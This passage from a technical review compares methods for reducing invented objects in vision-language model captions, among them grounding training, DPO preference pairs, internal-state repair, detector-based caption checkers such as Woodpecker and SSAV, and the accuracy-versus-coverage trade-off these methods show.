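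They combined a CLIP encoder with three language models, one of them with two different connectors, and trained each combination in four ways. The basic version learned from captions and yes-or-no questions. The second also learned to match phrases to places in the image. Given a phrase such as "the white mug", it had to produce the coordinates of a box around the object, and given the coordinates, it had to produce the phrase. The third version instead learned to write captions that included the coordinates of each object, and the fourth learned both extra tasks.

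The table shows the share of objects mentioned in the captions that were invented. The captions describe photographs from Objects365, a dataset with labels for 365 kinds of object. Objects365 is a fairer test than COCO because much of the training data came from COCO.

| Language model | No region training | Phrases and boxes | Captions with boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.5% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
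| Phi-3-mini | 13.0% | 13.3% | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.4% | 12.9% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Vicuna 7B, other connector | 15.8% | 15.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |

Only Llama-3 improved consistently. On COCO, no version differed from its basic model by more than 0.6 points. The models did learn to locate things. Adding captions with boxes to the phrase task raised the share of phrases that Vicuna located correctly from 62% to 74% on one test, but the share of objects it invented barely changed.

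The yes-or-no results could explain the earlier optimism. Training on phrases and boxes raised accuracy on adversarial questions and lowered it on random questions in all 12 comparisons. On objects outside COCO's list, Llama-3's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 64.6% on adversarial questions and fell from 78.5% to 70.5% on random ones. The training had probably made the models more likely to answer "no", whereas VCD makes them more likely to answer "yes".

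Making the trained models write bounding boxes into their captions reduced the share of invented objects on Objects365 by an average of 1.1 points, but coverage, the share of labelled objects that the captions mention, fell from 27% to 24%. On COCO, coverage fell by 6.4 points and the share of invented objects hardly changed. Captions with boxes can still be wrong. One model drew a box for a woman who was not in the painting, and another located a rhinoceros correctly but called it an elephant.

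Geigle and colleagues used less training data than many larger projects and wrote the boxes as ordinary text, so a different design might do better. *PostAlign* (2025) reports that a separate module for boxes and outlines clearly outperformed boxes written as text on HaloQuest. HaloQuest tests answers to questions, so this finding does not overturn the result for free captions. A survey, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), concludes that the link between grounding and invented objects needs more research.

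### Pre-training on object words

A model can also learn to link words to the image without bounding boxes. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared several pre-training objectives for a captioning model that uses a CLIP encoder. They fine-tuned each version on COCO captions and tested it on COCO and on NoCaps photographs of objects that COCO's captions rarely cover. The table gives the share of captions with an invented object after pre-training on three million image-caption pairs from the web.

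| Pre-training goal | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| No extra pre-training | 11.6% | 33.5% |
| Matching images with captions, as CLIP does | 11.7% | 33.8% |
| Writing captions | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Writing captions and filling in hidden object words | 9.0% | 13.1% |

Training the model to match images with captions made no difference to how often it invented objects. Its encoder had already done the same task on CLIP's 400 million pairs, so three million more could hardly have added much. Training the model to write captions more than halved the rate on NoCaps, presumably because the decoder had otherwise learned to caption from COCO alone.

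In the last version, the researchers hid the object words in a caption, as in "a white ___ on a ___", and trained the model to restore them. This cut the COCO rate by 17.4%, from 10.9% to 9.0%, while hiding 15% of all words at random cut it by only 1.7%. However, the hidden words came from the lists of objects that the test checks, so the benefit could be smaller for objects not on those lists, such as a guitar or a kettle.

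Dai and colleagues also pre-trained a model on Visual Genome, whose short captions each describe one detail of an image. Hallucination rates fell to 9.8% on COCO and 13.9% on NoCaps, partly because the model named fewer objects per caption (0.08 fewer on COCO and 0.24 fewer on NoCaps).

### Training on pairs of captions

Rewarding a model for whole captions with high CIDEr scores can lead it to invent more objects, as happened with the 2018 models. In Dai and colleagues' tests on NoCaps, it raised the share of one model's captions that contained invented objects from 21.2% to 32.1%. Preference training also uses whole captions, but in pairs where one is more accurate than the other.

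The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and trains the new model to shift probability from the worse caption, $y_l$, to the better one, $y_w$. For one pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

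where $\pi$ is the probability under the new model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference, both given the image and the prompt. The number $\beta$, often 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the new model to the reference.

Here, the better caption is "a mug on a kitchen counter next to a kettle", and the worse one ends in "fridge" instead. If the probabilities of the shared words stay the same, only the last word matters. The first row uses the made-up figures from the kitchen example.

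| State of the model | Probability of "kettle" | Probability of "fridge" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| "Kettle" doubles, "fridge" halves | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.626 |
| Both fall, "fridge" by more | 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.626 |

The last two rows have the same loss because DPO compares only relative changes. In the last row, the correct caption has become *less* likely, and 79% of the probability has gone to other words.

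The same property causes trouble when another model writes the better caption. Suppose the model being trained has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing GPT-4V's corrected caption. Raising that to four in a trillion also lowers the loss to 0.626, but in practice the model will still never write the caption. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that the pairs should be on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written both captions. They overstate the problem when they say the model can *never* learn off-policy captions, which is strictly true only of captions with zero probability.

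The remedy has four steps. First, LLaVA-1.5 describes images. GPT-4V then corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. Next, ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected text and other good responses makes the model more likely to produce such text. Finally, DPO trains the fine-tuned model further, with an added term that discourages the better caption from losing probability. The smaller model got stuck repeating itself in 6.7% of its descriptions without that term and in 0.6% with it.

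The table shows results on AMBER, with 4,800 training examples. "Errors" is the share of descriptions with a hallucination.

| Training | 7B, errors | 7B, coverage | 13B, errors | 13B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

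Yang and colleagues credit the on-policy data for the difference between the last two rows. The 13B results support this explanation, since DPO reduced errors by 8.6 points after fine-tuning but only 4.3 without it. In the 7B model, DPO reduced errors by about 12 points with or without fine-tuning, so the gains from the two steps may have just added together. Fine-tuning also trains the model on good descriptions, which would help even if on-policy data made no difference.

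Other methods avoid outside corrections. In RLAIF-V, the model writes both captions and a stronger model chooses between them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, RLAIF-V reduced the 7B model's errors to 16.2% with coverage of 50.4%, though it used 16,000 examples. *P²-DPO* (2026) crops the part of the image that the model attends to, makes two versions of the crop and pairs the model's own responses to the two versions.

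Preference training adds no computation when the model writes captions, but it makes the model less likely to say that an object is present. On POPE's adversarial questions, the published accuracy and precision imply that the share of absent objects the 7B model wrongly said were present fell from 10% to 3%. But the share of present objects it recognised also fell, from 80% to 68%, and its overall accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 82.6%.

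### Repairing the model's internal state

Pairs of captions can also guide a repair that leaves the model's weights alone. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, ran 5,000 images through each model twice, once with an accurate description and once with a description containing invented objects. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each description. Their method, ResOT, looks for directions in which the states for wrong descriptions vary strongly but those for accurate ones do not. While the model writes, ResOT shifts its state along these directions:

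$$T(z) = \mu_F + A\,(z - \mu_H)$$

Here $z$ is the current position, $\mu_H$ and $\mu_F$ are the average positions for wrong and accurate descriptions, and $A$ adjusts the spread. In a one-dimensional example, wrong descriptions average 4 with a spread of 2, and accurate ones average 1 with a spread of 1, so $A$ is 0.5. A state at 6 moves to $1 + 0.5 \times (6 - 4) = 2$. Some older methods would set it to 0 and erase whatever else the direction encodes. ResOT applies more of the shift when the state looks more like those for wrong descriptions.

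| Model | Captions with an invented object | Accuracy rating out of 10 | Detail rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.4% → 29.2% | 5.72 → 6.77 | 6.09 → 5.81 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 56.8% → 30.2% | 5.65 → 6.52 | 5.90 → 5.94 |
| InstructBLIP | 46.2% → 39.8% | 5.68 → 6.38 | 5.82 → 5.94 |

The baseline is greedy decoding, so these gains do not come from removing sampling randomness. They depend on both the choice of directions and the form of the repair. The same kind of shift along random directions left LLaVA's rate at 51.6%, and suppressing the chosen directions instead of repairing them gave 37.8%.

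GPT-4o rated LLaVA's captions as somewhat less detailed than before, and LLaVA wrote at 81% of its original speed. Zhao, Dong and colleagues also cite higher BLEU-1 scores as a sign of better captions. BLEU-1 measures the share of a caption's words that appear in human captions, which are short in COCO. A model can raise that share by leaving out correct details that the human writers did not mention.

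### Checking a finished caption

A separate program can check captions from any model, including commercial ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, introduced a five-stage version. For the caption "a white mug on a counter next to a fridge", it works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the objects: mug, counter and fridge.
2. It writes questions about their attributes, such as "What colour is the mug?", while a fixed template asks whether each object is present and how many there are.
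3. An object detector looks for the objects and counts them, and BLIP-2 answers the other questions.
4. The program turns the results into statements, such as "There is no fridge."
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the caption to fit the statements and adds the coordinates of each object.

The result should be "a white mug on a counter". If the caption had correctly mentioned the kettle and the detector had missed it, the program would have removed the kettle from the caption too. It would not normally add a kettle that the caption had left out, because it searches only for objects the caption names.

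The POPE results suggest how much depends on the detector. The table covers 300 adversarial questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.3% → 80.7% | 84.7% → 77.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0% → 82.3% | 41.3% → 80.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3% → 81.0% | 96.7% → 79.3% |
| Otter | 66.7% → 83.0% | 91.3% → 79.3% |

After Woodpecker's corrections, four very different models had nearly the same scores, so the final answers probably came mostly from the detector. The corrections helped MiniGPT-4, which had missed most of the objects, but the other three models now missed objects that they had previously identified. In another test, a dummy model that always answered "yes" was right 79.2% of the time after correction.

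Yin, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4V rate free-form descriptions. LLaVA's accuracy score rose from 7.1 to 7.8 out of 10, and its detail score from 7.1 to 8.6. This is weak evidence, because they used only ten description requests and the added coordinates counted as detail.

### Agreement between four searches

A detector's score can change with the wording of the search. Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV), which Ren and colleagues proposed in September 2026, therefore searches for each object four times, with phrases such as "fridge" and "a photo of fridge". It combines the strength of the matches with their agreement on a location:

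$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{match}} \times S_{\text{place}}}, \qquad S_{\text{place}} = \rho \, u \, d$$

$S_{\text{match}}$ is the average of the four best scores. In $S_{\text{place}}$, $\rho$ is the share of searches whose best boxes form one overlapping group, $u$ is how closely those boxes overlap, and $d$ is how clearly each beats the runner-up. The following figures are invented.

| Object | $S_{\text{match}}$ | $\rho$ | $u$ | $d$ | $S$ |
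|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| fridge | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the program would keep the kettle and delete the fridge. It edits the caption by fixed rules, without a language model.

On 500 COCO photographs, SSAV lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Ren and colleagues also deleted the same number of objects at random, which lowered the share to 43.4%, so more than a third of the improvement on this measure could come from deletion alone. The remaining improvement is good evidence that the detector picks out invented objects better than chance. Checking the location added little in captions, since the average match score alone lowered the share to 33.0%.

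SSAV rejected 464 of the 1,569 objects that the captions named. Only 373 of the named objects were known to be invented and another 38 were unclear, so at least 53 of the rejected objects were in the photographs. The number is probably much higher, because a third of the edited captions still contained an invented object.

The same problem appears in yes-or-no answers, where SSAV adjusts the model's preference instead of deleting words. On one set of adversarial questions, a moderate adjustment corrected 240 wrong answers but made 109 right ones wrong. A stronger adjustment lowered recall from 84.9% to 72.1%. On random questions, where LLaVA made fewer errors to begin with, average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%.

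Checking added 16% to the time per image. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that small, partly hidden or repeated objects can weaken the agreement between searches. This is a problem for captioning because an object such as a kettle at the edge of the frame is hard for both the captioning model and the detector. Vision-language models cannot yet easily replace the detector. *GAVEL* (2026) tested whether current models, including GPT-5, could find and explain errors in captions and mark the relevant part of the image, and reports that the task remains difficult.

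### Fewer inventions by saying less

Yang and colleagues' results show how a model can lower its rate of invented objects partly by naming fewer objects. In photographs with 100 labelled objects in total, the original 7B model would mention 51.6 of them. Since 7.7% of the objects it names are invented, it would invent about $51.6 \times 0.077 / 0.923 = 4.3$ objects. The table repeats this calculation for each version, and the results are approximate because they treat averages over images as totals.

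| Training | Invented share | Real objects named | Invented objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.7% | 51.6 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5.6% | 52.8 | 3.1 |
| DPO only | 3.8% | 48.0 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 2.2% | 47.9 | 1.1 |

The full method removed 3.2 invented objects but also 3.7 real ones. The share of objects that were invented still fell by 71%, because real objects were much more common to begin with. Fine-tuning alone removed fewer invented objects but added real ones, so it may be the better choice for a blind reader who needs to know what is on the counter.

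Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, try to make the trade-off adjustable. Their method, CORAL, adds noise to one copy of the image, subtracts the same noise from another and scores how consistently each word's logit responds. Words without visual support should score below zero as often as above it, so if 40 words score above a cutoff and 4 score below its negative, about 10% of the 40 are probably unsupported. CORAL picks the cutoff to keep this share within a chosen limit. A very strict limit lowered accuracy on POPE because it also rejected real objects. The main test provides little evidence of whether CORAL can enforce a limit, since the limit was 10% and the unaltered models already averaged 9.4% to 9.7%.

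*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) reports that preference-trained models name fewer kinds of object even though their captions stay long, a loss that comparing captions of equal length does not fully show. At equal recall, their captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as those of the original model stopped early. Stopping the original model early also reproduced much of the reduction in invented objects. Letting the preference-trained models write more recovered few of the omitted objects, so the omissions were not simply due to stopping too soon.

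The original model's caption named about half of the objects that the preference-trained models missed. In one test, restoring lost objects brought three of these models to within a point of the original's recall. The share of objects in their captions that were invented, counting each kind of object once per caption, was then 5.2 points lower than the original's for RLAIF-V, but only 1.9 and 1.1 points lower for the other two.
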